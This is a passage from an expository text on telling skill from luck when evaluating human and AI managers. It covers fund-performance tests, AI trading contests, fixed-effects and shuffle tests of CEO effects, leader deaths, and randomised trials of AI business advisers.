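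Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that this test misses some skill. When Fama and French drew months at random, a fund with 23 months of data could end up with as few as 11. Very short histories produce extreme results, so the simulations exaggerated the effect of luck and the test failed to detect some skilled managers. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too readily. After correcting the test, Harvey and Liu found evidence of funds beating the market that fell between the results of the two earlier studies. Researchers have continued to disagree about how many funds have skill, even with decades of monthly data on thousands of them, and there is far less evidence on AI managers.

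### Trading contests between models

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a contest that began in April 2026. Ten models each had $100,000, the same tools and the same borrowing limits, and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index on live market data. After six weeks, Alibaba's Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far apart ten equally skilled models would have finished. Wang had models trade American shares through past market periods and reran the same model with only the *seed* changed, the number that fixes a simulation's random events. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a bell curve, ten runs with that much variation would typically finish about 14 points apart from best to worst, more than half of the 25 points in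 the Hong Kong contest. The comparison is loose, because Wang's agents traded different assets over different periods, and borrowing enlarges both gains and losses. The 14-point estimate also covers only the randomness in a model's own choices. A model that happened to favour the dollar in a month when the dollar rose was also lucky, but the contest can't reveal this kind of luck because it ran through those six weeks only once.

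HKU Business School warns that six weeks of trading is not a definitive measure of a model's long-term ability. But it concludes that models which excel at reasoning tests do not necessarily trade best, because its trading ranking differed from its earlier results on reasoning. A trading ranking determined largely by luck would also differ from those results, even if reasoning helped a great deal.

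An earlier contest gives a crude check on whether winners repeat. In Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each for just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists Qwen first, with $12,231, and DeepSeek second. In Hong Kong, Qwen won again and DeepSeek came last. If all ten models in Hong Kong had been equally good, Qwen would still have had a one in ten chance of winning. The companies had also released newer versions between the two contests. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, from Alpha Arena's organisers, promises more statistical rigour and more controls in later seasons.

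Studies with more data have found little difference in skill. In 91 runs of six models, Wang found no statistically significant alpha, and the agents' choices did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same sectors. Exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on the same 416 situations, recorded from agents trading with real money, so no model could benefit from an easier market. The study could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions, although some were much more consistent in what they chose.

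### The best of a hundred

Luck misleads people most when they pick the best of many results. Suppose a company puts the same model in charge of 100 similar cafés. Their annual profits average $40,000, and luck makes them vary with a standard deviation of $10,000. The best café will typically earn about $65,000, but it has the same manager as the other 99, so the best forecast for its next year is $40,000. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*, and it happens even if the manager, the café and the market stay the same.

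Where managers do differ in skill, part of the lead survives:

expected next result = average + k × (last result − average)

Here k is the share of the variation between managers that comes from lasting differences in skill. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research that attributes about 92% of the differences between funds' performance to noise, so k is at most 0.08. If cafés were like funds, the winner could expect to keep at most $2,000 of its $25,000 lead.

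Significance tests also need adjusting when there are many candidates. If a hundred managers are all exactly as good as the baseline, on average two or three will still pass the usual threshold for being better, and there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm, in either direction, near 5%. A manager with an r of 0.5 then needs a record of 48 years instead of 15. Anyone who looks for gifted chief executives among thousands of firms faces the same difficulty.

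The adjustment works only if the evaluator knows how many candidates there were. Fama and French report that fund companies start new funds with their own money and typically open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive, so the failures never enter the databases. A seller of AI managers could do the same by trying its system in 100 shops and publishing the results of the three that did well. A buyer can ask for the results of every deployment, or let the seller pick its best shops from last year's results and judge those shops only on the next year's. The second method is fair but can miss real differences in skill. As Fama and French point out, a ranking based on a short period is mostly noise, so last year's winners may not win again even when some managers are better than others.

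Luck is easier to measure with AI managers than with human ones, because a company can run many copies of one model with the same harness but can't hire the same person a hundred times. If a simulation starts every copy from the same conditions, any spread in their results must come from chance. That spread gives a direct estimate of how large a gap between two models has to be before it suggests a real difference between them. In real cafés, the spread also includes differences between neighbourhoods and staff.

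## Separating the manager's effect from the organisation's

Running one AI model in many cafés shows how much the cafés' results vary, but a mediocre manager can still look talented if the café is on a busy street. Researchers who study human executives have spent half a century trying to separate an executive's effect from the organisation's, mostly using ordinary company accounts.

The oldest method is *variance decomposition*, which the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor applied in 1972 to 167 large American corporations, using data from 1946 to 1965. The analyst collects a measure such as return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the firm owns) for many firms and years, then adds sets of labels to a regression one at a time: the calendar year, the industry, the firm and finally the chief executive. R² is the share of the variation in results that the labels account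 for, and the analyst credits any rise in R² to the labels just added. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, cite one set of results as typical: 3.6% for the year, 11.8% for the industry, 19.1% for the firm and 13.4% for the chief executive, with 52.1% unexplained. Most estimates of the chief executive's share, called the "CEO effect", are near 15%.

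Scholars disagreed about whether to call such numbers large. Many took Lieberson and O'Connor's study as evidence that circumstances leave leaders little influence, but Thomas (1988) argued that it and its successors had in fact shown that leaders make a difference. A more basic problem is that the estimate depends on the order in which factors are entered into the analysis. If one chief executive ran a firm for most of the period, its high profits could be due to the executive or to the firm, and the method attributes them to whichever is entered first. When Quigley and Graffin entered the chief executives before everything else, their estimate of the CEO effect rose from 18% to 53%.

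### Managers who change firms

Dividing the credit properly requires seeing the same manager in a different firm. The usual tool is a *two-way fixed-effects* regression:

result = firm effect + manager effect + year effect + controls + error

A fixed effect is a constant that the regression estimates for each firm, manager or year. The controls are measured variables that change over time, such as the firm's size. The error is everything else, including luck.

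Take an invented example with two hotels and three managers. The table shows average yearly profit after removing the year effects.

| Hotel | First three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Ana: $100,000 | Ben: $80,000 |
| Airport | Carl: $40,000 | Ana: $60,000 |

Ben managed the harbour hotel and Carl managed the airport hotel, and Ben's made twice as much profit. Ana managed both hotels at different times and made $40,000 more at the harbour, so the better location is worth $40,000. Ben made $20,000 less than Ana at the harbour, and Carl made $20,000 less than Ana at the airport. Ben and Carl are therefore equally good, and the whole difference between their profits comes from the hotels.

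If Ana had retired after three years and a fourth manager, Dora, had earned the $60,000 at the airport, we couldn't tell whether the harbour hotel was worth $40,000 more or the two hotels were identical and the harbour had better managers. We could add any sum to the harbour's effect and subtract it from Ana's and Ben's without changing any prediction. We would still know that Ana earned more than Ben at the same hotel, but the difference might be due to a ferry line closing when she left. We can compare managers who worked at different firms only when a manager moves between firms.

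This puts a lot of weight on Ana. If $10,000 of her profit at the airport came from a conference that happened to take place nearby, the true gap between the hotels is $50,000, and Carl was only $10,000 behind her. The regression would then undervalue the harbour hotel by $10,000 and overrate Ben, compared with Carl, by the same amount. In general, if *u* is the error in the estimated gap between two firms, and *v* is the luck of the managers who stayed put,

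estimated firm gap = true firm gap + u

estimated manager gap = true manager gap + v − u

Because *u* appears in both lines, it makes firms and managers each look more varied than they are. Its opposite signs also make it falsely appear that good managers work at bad firms. With more movers between the two firms, *u* averages out. Economists call this distortion *limited-mobility bias* because it is worst when few people move. In *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2020) found that it was severe in records of workers and employers from the United States and several European countries. After they corrected for it, differences between firms accounted for less of the inequality in pay, and highly paid workers clustered in high-paying firms in every country studied, usually strongly.

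*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) is the best-known study of executives who moved between firms. It followed just over 500 top managers through about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two firms. The sample included 117 people who moved from one chief executive job to another, 63% of whom changed industry.

When Bertrand and Schoar added managers to a regression that already contained firms, years and controls, the adjusted R² (which includes a penalty for each added variable) rose by more than 5 percentage points for return on assets and about 11 for the number of acquisitions. A manager at the 75th percentile was associated with a return on assets about 3 percentage points higher, and one at the 25th percentile with a return about 3 points lower. If a manager's first firm had carried one point more debt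 than expected, the manager's second firm typically carried about half a point more. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers caused these differences, because firms do not pick their executives at random.

Supervisors provide much more data, because their teams' output can be counted every day. Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015), in *The Value of Bosses*, used records from a large service company in which 23,878 workers did the same computer-based task under 1,940 bosses between June 2006 and May 2010. The records cover about 2,950 days of individual work per boss, compared with roughly ten annual accounts per manager in Bertrand and Schoar's data. Replacing a boss from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a worker to a team of nine would. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave. These results are more precise than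 those for executives, but they concern a narrow job, since a supervisor in such a company doesn't decide what it sells.

### How chance produces a CEO effect

A regression that estimates a separate constant for every manager will find differences between managers even in random numbers. *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) used this fact to challenge older estimates of the CEO effect. In real accounts, chief executives appeared to explain 17.7% of the variation in firms' return on assets. Fitza then replaced every firm's return with a random number, kept all the labels in place and repeated the analysis 100 times. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, yet they appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation. Fitza concluded that the part of the CEO effect that clearly exceeds chance is only 4% to 5%.

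The size of this illusion is easy to predict. Quigley and Graffin, who repeated the exercise, had 3,627 chief executives in 1,399 firms, with 20,348 yearly results. Once the regression has a label for every firm, the chief executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 more. Each added label absorbs on average about one part in 20,348 of pure noise, so luck alone should produce a CEO effect of 2,228/20,348, or 11%. Their simulations averaged 11.0%. (Fitza's figure was higher mainly because he included people who served for a single year, whose label fits their one result perfectly.)

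Quigley and Graffin objected that Fitza had ignored the standard remedy, adjusted R². In their data, it gave a CEO effect of zero for the random numbers and 13% for the real accounts. Multilevel analysis, which estimates how widely CEOs' effects are spread instead of fitting a separate constant for each person, gave 0.1% for the random numbers and about 22% for the real accounts. Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method the analyst uses.

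Quigley and Graffin were right about the random numbers, but those numbers were independent of each other, whereas a real firm's luck can last for years. If a new factory keeps a hotel full for six years and one manager happens to be in charge throughout, the regression data will include six good results in a row under that manager's name. Neither adjusted R² nor multilevel analysis, in the forms used in this dispute, removes that kind of luck.

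Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that does allow for it. It has four steps:

1. Regress the results on a label for each leader and record R².
2. Within each organisation, shuffle the order in which its leaders served, but keep each term in one piece and at its original length. The results stay where they were.
3. Run the regression again with the shuffled terms and record the new R².
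4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled terms fit at least as well as the real ones.

That share is the p-value. Suppose a shop earns 10, 10 and 4 in three successive years, the first two under one manager and the last under another. The real terms fit perfectly, with an R² of 1. If the managers' order is reversed, the second manager is assigned the first 10 and the first manager is assigned the other 10 and the 4, which gives an R² of 0.25. The real order fits better, as it should if the managers differ. But with only two possible orders, the real one would fit better half the time by chance, so the test needs many shops or many managers to support any conclusion. It also needs terms of different lengths, because two managers with two years each produce the same R² in either order.

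Lasting luck raises R² for the real and shuffled terms alike, so it cancels out of the comparison. In large American cities, mayors' real terms accounted for 60.8% of the variation in local employment growth, but shuffled terms accounted for 60.6% on average. The adjusted R² of the shuffled terms was still 52.5%, so the remedy that Quigley and Graffin proposed would not have removed the false appearance of a large mayoral effect.

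The table gives some of the main results. Berry and Fowler estimated the share of variation due to leaders by simulating leaders of known influence and finding which simulations matched the real data.

| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share due to leaders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | 24% | 0.003 |
| National leaders, lasting democracies only | Economic growth | 0% | 0.506 |
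| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 0.038 |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 0.429 |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0% | 0.411 |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 22% | 0.030 |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Wins | 21% | 0.015 |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Wins | 30% | below 0.001 |

Cash holdings were the only one of nine business outcomes to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the nine were independent and chief executives made no difference to any of them, at least one would still pass 37% of the time. However, in the simulations the test usually missed leaders' effects when they accounted for 5% of the variation, though in most settings it reliably found them when they accounted for 15%.

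The test also compares leaders only with each other. If boards hire only capable people who perform about equally well, it will find no effect, even though a randomly chosen person might ruin the firm. It doesn't identify the good leaders either. To do that, Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 football leagues in which coaches made no difference. Only five of these leagues produced a coach with a record as good as Bill Belichick's over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots. No coach in NFL history could be distinguished from a lucky one before his fifth season.

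### Departures nobody chose

Lasting differences between managers' results still don't prove that the managers caused them. A board that has decided to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, and when costs fall, the effect of the board's decision is counted in the regression as the manager's. Bertrand and Schoar checked for this by treating each manager as having joined the second firm three years early. If the firm had already been changing, the manager's habits should have been visible in its accounts before the manager arrived, and mostly they weren't. But Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that a board could decide on a change and wait for the new manager to arrive before carrying it out.

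*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) pressed this objection by separating departures that a board might have wanted from those it could not have planned. An earlier version of the study, described in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 American firms between 1990 and 2007. It found no unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, natural retirements. Fee and colleagues did find unusually large changes in policy after the other departures. These changes were larger when the firm had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards pick managers for their style and that the style then has an effect. The evidence therefore mainly challenges the assumption that a fixed-effects estimate from ordinary turnover predicts what would happen if someone moved a manager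 at random.

Deaths have given clearer results in politics. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*. In their 2005 paper of the same name, they tested whether a country's growth rate shifted more around these deaths than it otherwise would. It did, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer rules constrain the leader. Berry and Fowler found an effect of nearly the same size by shuffling terms, with a leader one standard deviation better than average adding about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain, because Easterly and Pennings found individual leaders with statistically significant effects on growth no more often in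 non-democratic countries.

A death removes a leader, but it also disrupts the organisation, and either could affect the results. One way to separate the two is to study disruptions in which the leader stays. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched Danish company accounts to the civil registry and found 6,753 firms where the chief executive or one of their close relatives had died. In the two years around a chief executive's own death, the operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points compared with the industry. After a relative's death, it fell by 0.7 points, although the chief executive was still in place. The largest fall among these followed the death of a child, while the death of a mother-in-law was followed by a small improvement that could easily be chance. Deaths among board members had no reliable effect. The differences in profitability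 disappeared from the third year on.

The same economists, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, later examined hospital stays among the chief executives of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 (*Do CEOs Matter?*, 2020). A ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. The chief executives probably missed much more work than their time in hospital, since employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who weren't admitted. A failing business might make its boss ill, so they repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. They repeated it again using only the deadliest diseases, since nobody would put off treatment for those until a quiet month. The results held both times. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half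 the effect.

These findings can be consistent with the studies that found no CEO effect, because the baselines differ. The hospitalisation research compared a firm while its chief executive was in hospital with the same firm while the chief executive was at work. Fee and colleagues compared one chief executive with the successor, and Berry and Fowler compared chief executives with each other. A firm can depend heavily on having someone competent in charge and still do equally well under any of several competent people.

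Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 deaths of American chief executives, 152 of them sudden. After a sudden death, return on assets fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but the changes varied much more than at similar firms. The share price fell by at least 13% within about four days in a tenth of cases, and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors' reactions were informed, since firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms over the next three years, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

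This can't fully account for the result of Fee and colleagues, who looked at the spread of policy changes as well as at averages. A better explanation may be that they pooled sudden deaths with those that followed a long illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in performance after deaths that followed a long illness, perhaps because the firms had months to prepare.

### When the manager is an AI model

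An AI model can work in hundreds of firms at once, which removes some of the worst difficulties of studying people. Any firm that switches from one model to another that other firms also use provides a comparison like Ana's, so an evaluator could have thousands of comparisons and very little limited-mobility bias. Fitza's objection is also much weaker here. If 1,000 firms used ten models over five years, the models would add nine labels to 5,000 yearly results, and independent luck would produce a "model effect" of less than 0.2%, compared with 11% for chief executives.

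But luck is not independent when copies of a model think alike. Suppose that every copy of one model expects a warm spring and orders too much ice cream. A hundred cafés lose money, and the regression reports with great confidence that the model is a bad manager, although it made one wrong guess a hundred times. If any two cafés' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n cafés provide as much information as

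n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 cafés and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about nine, and no number of additional cafés can bring it above ten. More years or more varied kinds of business would help, because a wrong guess about the spring is unlikely to recur in every season or to hurt a hardware shop.

Firms also choose their models. A company that expects to grow may pay for the most expensive one, which then gets credit for growth that would have happened anyway. Poor results can also prompt a change, as they did at the Stockholm café. Berry and Fowler found that chief executives' departures were almost unrelated to the previous year's results, whereas a football coach with a season one standard deviation better than usual was 13 percentage points less likely to be replaced. Replacing a model takes less effort than firing a coach, because there is no contract to buy out,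 so the link between results and replacement could be even stronger for models. Like Bertrand and Schoar, evaluators can check whether a firm's results had begun to change before it changed models. Assigning models at random would remove the problem, but few firms are likely to agree.

The AI equivalent of a manager's unplanned departure is a developer retiring a model, which forces every firm using it to switch, whether business is good or bad. An evaluator could compare these firms with others whose model remained available over the same months. Since developers tend to announce retirements in advance, the closest human parallel is a death after a long illness, for which Jenter and colleagues found little effect on performance. The firm also still chooses the replacement. Outages resemble a manager's hospital stays, because the firm and the model remain the same and only the model's presence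 changes. An evaluator could use them to measure how much a shop depends on its agent for daily orders, but not to judge the agent's strategy, because a pricing policy or a lease stays in force while the agent is offline.

If a company always sells its model with the same harness, meaning its own memory system and tools, the model is like a manager who has only ever worked at one hotel. The regression can estimate only the joint effect of the model and the harness, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. The joint effect is enough for a customer who wants to buy the package, but one deciding whether to replace the model or improve its memory needs data from firms that run the same model in different harnesses and different models in the same harness. Andon Labs' radio stations have a similar limitation. As long as Claude always runs the same station, that station's share of the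 audience could be due to Claude or to the station's music and early listeners. The simplest remedy would be for the models to swap stations.

Time is the hardest constraint. Bertrand and Schoar required three years at each firm so that managers had time to affect it, and the executives they studied stayed about five years on average. The café in Stockholm had its first model for about six weeks. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, the estimate also averages over several different managers. If every firm moves to the new version in the same month, nobody can separate the version's effect from that of other events that month, because the month effect absorbs both. Staggered switches avoid this, provided the firms that wait are not systematically weaker or more cautious.

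For work that yields a result every day, such as ordering stock or answering customers, a few months may be enough, as the data on supervisors suggest. The effects of choosing a market or signing a ten-year lease usually appear after the model responsible has been retired. An evaluator could pool results from several versions by the same developer to get a longer record, but would have to assume that each new version inherits the strategic judgement of the old one.

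## Randomised trials of managers and AI advisers

In a randomised trial, researchers assign managers to firms at random, so the firms' own reasons for choosing a manager can't distort the comparison. In the earlier example of two station kiosks, the AI would have lowered profit by $8,000 at the growing station and raised it by $10,000 at the shrinking one, an average effect of +$1,000. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide which kiosk gets the AI. If the growing station's kiosk gets it, the AI appears to add $37,000, as before. If the shrinking station's kiosk gets it, that kiosk earns $25,000 and the human's earns $60,000, so the AI appears to lower profit by $35,000. Both estimates are badly wrong, but their average is exactly $1,000. The AI is equally likely to get either station, so over many pairs of kiosks the errors cancel out and leave the average effect, even though nobody has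 seen any kiosk under both managers.

Cancelling them out takes many kiosks. The result from a single pair typically differs from the true average by $36,000. With 100 similar pairs, the typical error falls to $3,600, which is still several times the effect the owner wants to measure.

### How many businesses a trial needs

If profits vary between businesses with a standard deviation of s, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d, each group needs

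n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser on 640 small businesses in Kenya, and their data show how demanding this is. In the final appendix, Otis and colleagues put the average monthly profit of the businesses without the adviser at 25,699 shillings, about $160, with a standard deviation of 27,924. The spread was larger than the average, as it often is among small firms. A trial that measured profit once in such businesses would need these numbers:

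| Average change in profit | Businesses in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7,400 |
| 10% | 1,850 |
| 25% | 300 |

Evaluators need fewer businesses if they know what each one earned before the trial. They use the earlier profits to predict the later ones, then compare the groups on the difference between actual and predicted profits. If earlier and later profits have a correlation of ρ, the required number of businesses is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. Otis and colleagues did this with three surveys before the trial and four after it, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. Their estimate was about as precise as one from twice as many businesses surveyed once.

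### Managers chosen by lottery

A laboratory can assign management jobs at random, which few companies would do. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) recruited 555 people through the University of Essex and made 186 of them managers. Each manager led four teams in turn, each with two randomly drawn workers. A team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its overall score was the lowest of its three subject scores. Managers decided who worked on which subject. They could see the overall score but not which subject was lowest, so they had to ask their workers.

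Every participant had already solved similar problems alone. Weidmann and colleagues used those results to predict each team's score, then checked whether some managers' teams consistently beat the prediction. Because workers were assigned at random, the manager was the likely reason when this happened. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.03. When the manager's own problem-solving was also counted, the effect was 0.28, about the same as the gain from workers whose combined skill was one standard deviation higher.

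The trial also randomised how people became managers. In about half the sessions they were chosen by lottery, and in the rest the job went to whoever wanted it most. Teams whose managers had wanted the job most scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams with lottery managers, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Among the lottery managers alone, the manager effect was 0.18 (p = 0.19), so the main result depends on pooling both groups.

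Two tests predicted which lottery managers did well. One used unfamiliar puzzles to measure reasoning, and the other was a game of assigning fictional workers to tasks. Scores on each test correlated with the manager's contribution at just over 0.2, while age, gender and work experience predicted almost nothing. Good managers also monitored the work more closely. In an earlier version of the study, *How Do You Find A Good Manager?* (2024), 16% of teams ended with someone working on a subject that could no longer raise the score, but a manager one standard deviation above average halved that rate.

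The two tests alone may not show how well an AI would manage a team, because the correlations come from people, whose scores on the tests tend to go with other abilities. An AI could assign fictional workers perfectly in a test and still fail to notice when a real worker was stuck.

Each manager led four teams, which was enough to find signs that managers differ but too few to identify the good ones. Based on the study's figures, lasting skill accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in managers' four-team averages. Raising that share to four-fifths would take around 70 teams per manager. At 15 minutes a team, a human manager would need more than 17 hours to lead that many, while an AI could lead them all at once.

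Results outside the laboratory suggest that the task measures something relevant to real jobs. Weidmann and colleagues found job histories for 73 of the managers, and those who scored one standard deviation higher had received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a typical rate of 0.25. At a South American grocery chain, a store manager one standard deviation above average added about $4.1 million to a store's annual sales, or roughly a quarter. The chain did not move managers between stores at random, so this estimate has the same weaknesses as any study of ordinary turnover.

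### Teams of AI agents

Recruiting people to fill the teams is the expensive part of such an experiment. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replace the human followers. Each of 249 people led six teams of humans and six teams of agents running on GPT-4o. A team might have to work out why a machine had broken down. Each of the three followers held clues that the others lacked, and the leader had to draw them out by text chat and then assign probabilities to five possible answers.

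People who led humans well also led the agents well. The correlation between their two average scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the noise in averages of only six teams. The corrected correlation was still 0.69 after controlling for the leaders' reasoning, puzzle-solving and typing skills. In both settings, the better leaders asked more questions and exchanged more messages with their teams. Leaders who expressed positive emotion did clearly better with human teams, but the link was weak with AI teams. The human version cost $114 per participant and the AI version $23.

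An evaluator could use the same design to compare an AI leader with human leaders. The version with AI followers would need to be validated again, because the correlation of 0.81 was measured on human leaders. A model that leads copies of itself may understand their messages unusually well, which would make its score a poor measure of how well it leads people. Both experiments also used short problems with known answers, so they are better suited to judging supervision than strategy.

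### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The Kenyan trial used real businesses and measured revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues recruited owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the businesses ranged from food stalls to poultry farms. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a WhatsApp assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received business guides written for small firms in developing countries. Owners rarely use such guides, so they served as a placebo. Both groups got something from the researchers and had a similar reason to report good news in the surveys.

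On average, the assistant had no detectable effect over the next two months. The 2024 version of the study estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, or roughly a 6% loss to a 17% gain in monthly profit. The trial could therefore rule out a large average benefit, but not one that most owners would welcome.

The average combined two different results. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in 2026, found that businesses with below-median results before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The tendency of struggling businesses to recover by themselves can't explain the difference, because it applied equally to both groups in the trial. The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence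 of benefit. After a correction for testing several effects, the p-values in the appendix are 0.02 for the loss among weaker businesses and 0.09 for the gain among stronger ones.

Owners of strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In the weaker group, 41% of owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among owners with it. Owners of stronger businesses more often described specific improvements, such as backup power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This part of the analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that discounts caused the losses. Some of the advertising may also have paid off after the surveys ended.

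An evaluator who read only the assistant's messages would have rated it about the same in both groups. The assistant's effect depended on how well the owner could pick a few useful suggestions out of about two dozen. A more capable model might help by offering fewer and better suggestions, or by asking more about the business first.

The baseline matters here too, because 38% of the owners in the control group were already using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, and nothing stopped them from continuing. For them, the trial compared one AI adviser with another. As AI spreads, control groups without it become harder to find, and researchers may have to vary something else. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) did so with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The treated firms received examples of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and then found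 44% more uses for it than the other firms did. That result measures the value of knowing where to use AI, not the quality of any model's advice, and a firm can find more uses for AI without earning more.

### Being offered advice and following it

A trial of an adviser randomises who is offered advice, and the owners decide what to do with it. In Kenya, 281 of the 322 owners with access sent the assistant at least one message, and some of those surely ignored the answers. Analysing only the owners who followed the advice brings back the confounders that randomisation removed.

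Suppose 2,000 shops take part in a trial, and an AI offers advice to half of them. In each half, 40% of the owners would follow the advice if offered it. Their shops are busier than the others and would earn $3,000 a month without the advice. Following it lowers a shop's earnings by $100 a month.

| Average monthly profit | Owners who would follow advice (40%) | Owners who would ignore it (60%) | Whole group |
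|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered advice | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Offered advice | $2,900 | $2,000 | $2,360 |

An analyst who compares the followers with the owners who ignored the advice sees $2,900 against $2,000 and concludes that it is worth $900 a month. Comparing the followers with the whole control group is no better, since it suggests a gain of $500. The correct comparison is between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, and it shows that the offer lowered profit by $40. Only 40% of the owners followed the advice, so the loss for each of them is

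effect of following = effect of the offer / share who follow = −$40 / 0.4 = −$100

The analyst can calculate this without knowing which owners in the control group would have followed the advice. The $40 is the relevant figure for a government considering giving every shop an AI adviser, because many owners will ignore the advice, while the $100 is more relevant to an owner who intends to follow it.

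The division is valid only if the offer changes nothing for owners who don't follow the advice and nobody in the control group gets the advice. Otis and colleagues met the second condition for their own assistant, which replied only to phone numbers on a list. The first is harder to meet. An owner who rejects a suggestion to cut prices may still have spent an evening going through the accounts and profited from that.

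Low take-up also makes the trial less sensitive. If 40% of owners follow the advice, the average effect of offering it is only 40% as large as the effect of following it, and the trial needs about six times as many shops (1/0.4²) to detect the effect as it would if every owner followed the advice.

People seldom follow all of the advice they get or none of it. The Kenyan owners chose among many suggestions, and owners of weak businesses chose differently from owners of strong ones. Dividing the effect of offering the assistant by the share of owners who used it gives the average effect of using it as they did. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had carried out every suggestion, let alone how GPT-4 would have run the shops itself. To learn how GPT-4 would have run them, researchers would have to randomise whether it or the owner makes the decisions.

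### Rivals, new models and small numbers

A business may improve by taking sales from its neighbours. Suppose an AI adviser brings each advised shop an extra $100 a week, $60 of which customers would otherwise have spent at unadvised shops in the trial. If the two groups are the same size, each unadvised shop loses $60 and the measured effect is $160. But if every shop had the adviser, each would gain only $40.

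Otis and colleagues thought the businesses in their trial were unlikely to have taken customers from each other, because they were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people. But they could have taken customers from rivals outside the trial. If so, the estimate is still right for an owner deciding whether to use the assistant, but it overstates the benefit to Kenya's economy. Otis and colleagues also noted that if most firms used AI, they might become more alike and compete harder on price, which would lower profits. Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole towns, but then they need many towns.

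AI models also change faster than trials finish. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Kenyan owners used it that autumn, and the final paper appeared in 2026, when much stronger models were available. The finding that owners differ in how well they choose among suggestions may still hold for newer models, but the percentages probably won't. To keep an update from making the results harder to interpret, researchers can use one version throughout, or keep enrolling businesses and randomly assign each new one to the old model or its replacement.

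Even a perfect trial measures an average effect, which may not match the effect on any firm in it. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to predict which owners the assistant would help. The half predicted to benefit less lost 0.27 standard deviations on average, and the other half gained 0.35. An owner who read only that the average effect was close to zero might have concluded that using the assistant would make little difference. Breaking the results down by type of business helps, but each type needs a large sample of its own.

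There are too few very large organisations to run a useful randomised trial on them. Detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations takes about 130 organisations in each group. With ten in each, the smallest effect a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is 1.25 standard deviations, far larger than any in the Kenyan study. A trial on 20 central banks would therefore miss most of the differences an AI adviser could plausibly make, even if all 20 agreed to random assignment. A large firm can instead randomise the thousands of smaller decisions it makes.

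## Experiments inside one organisation

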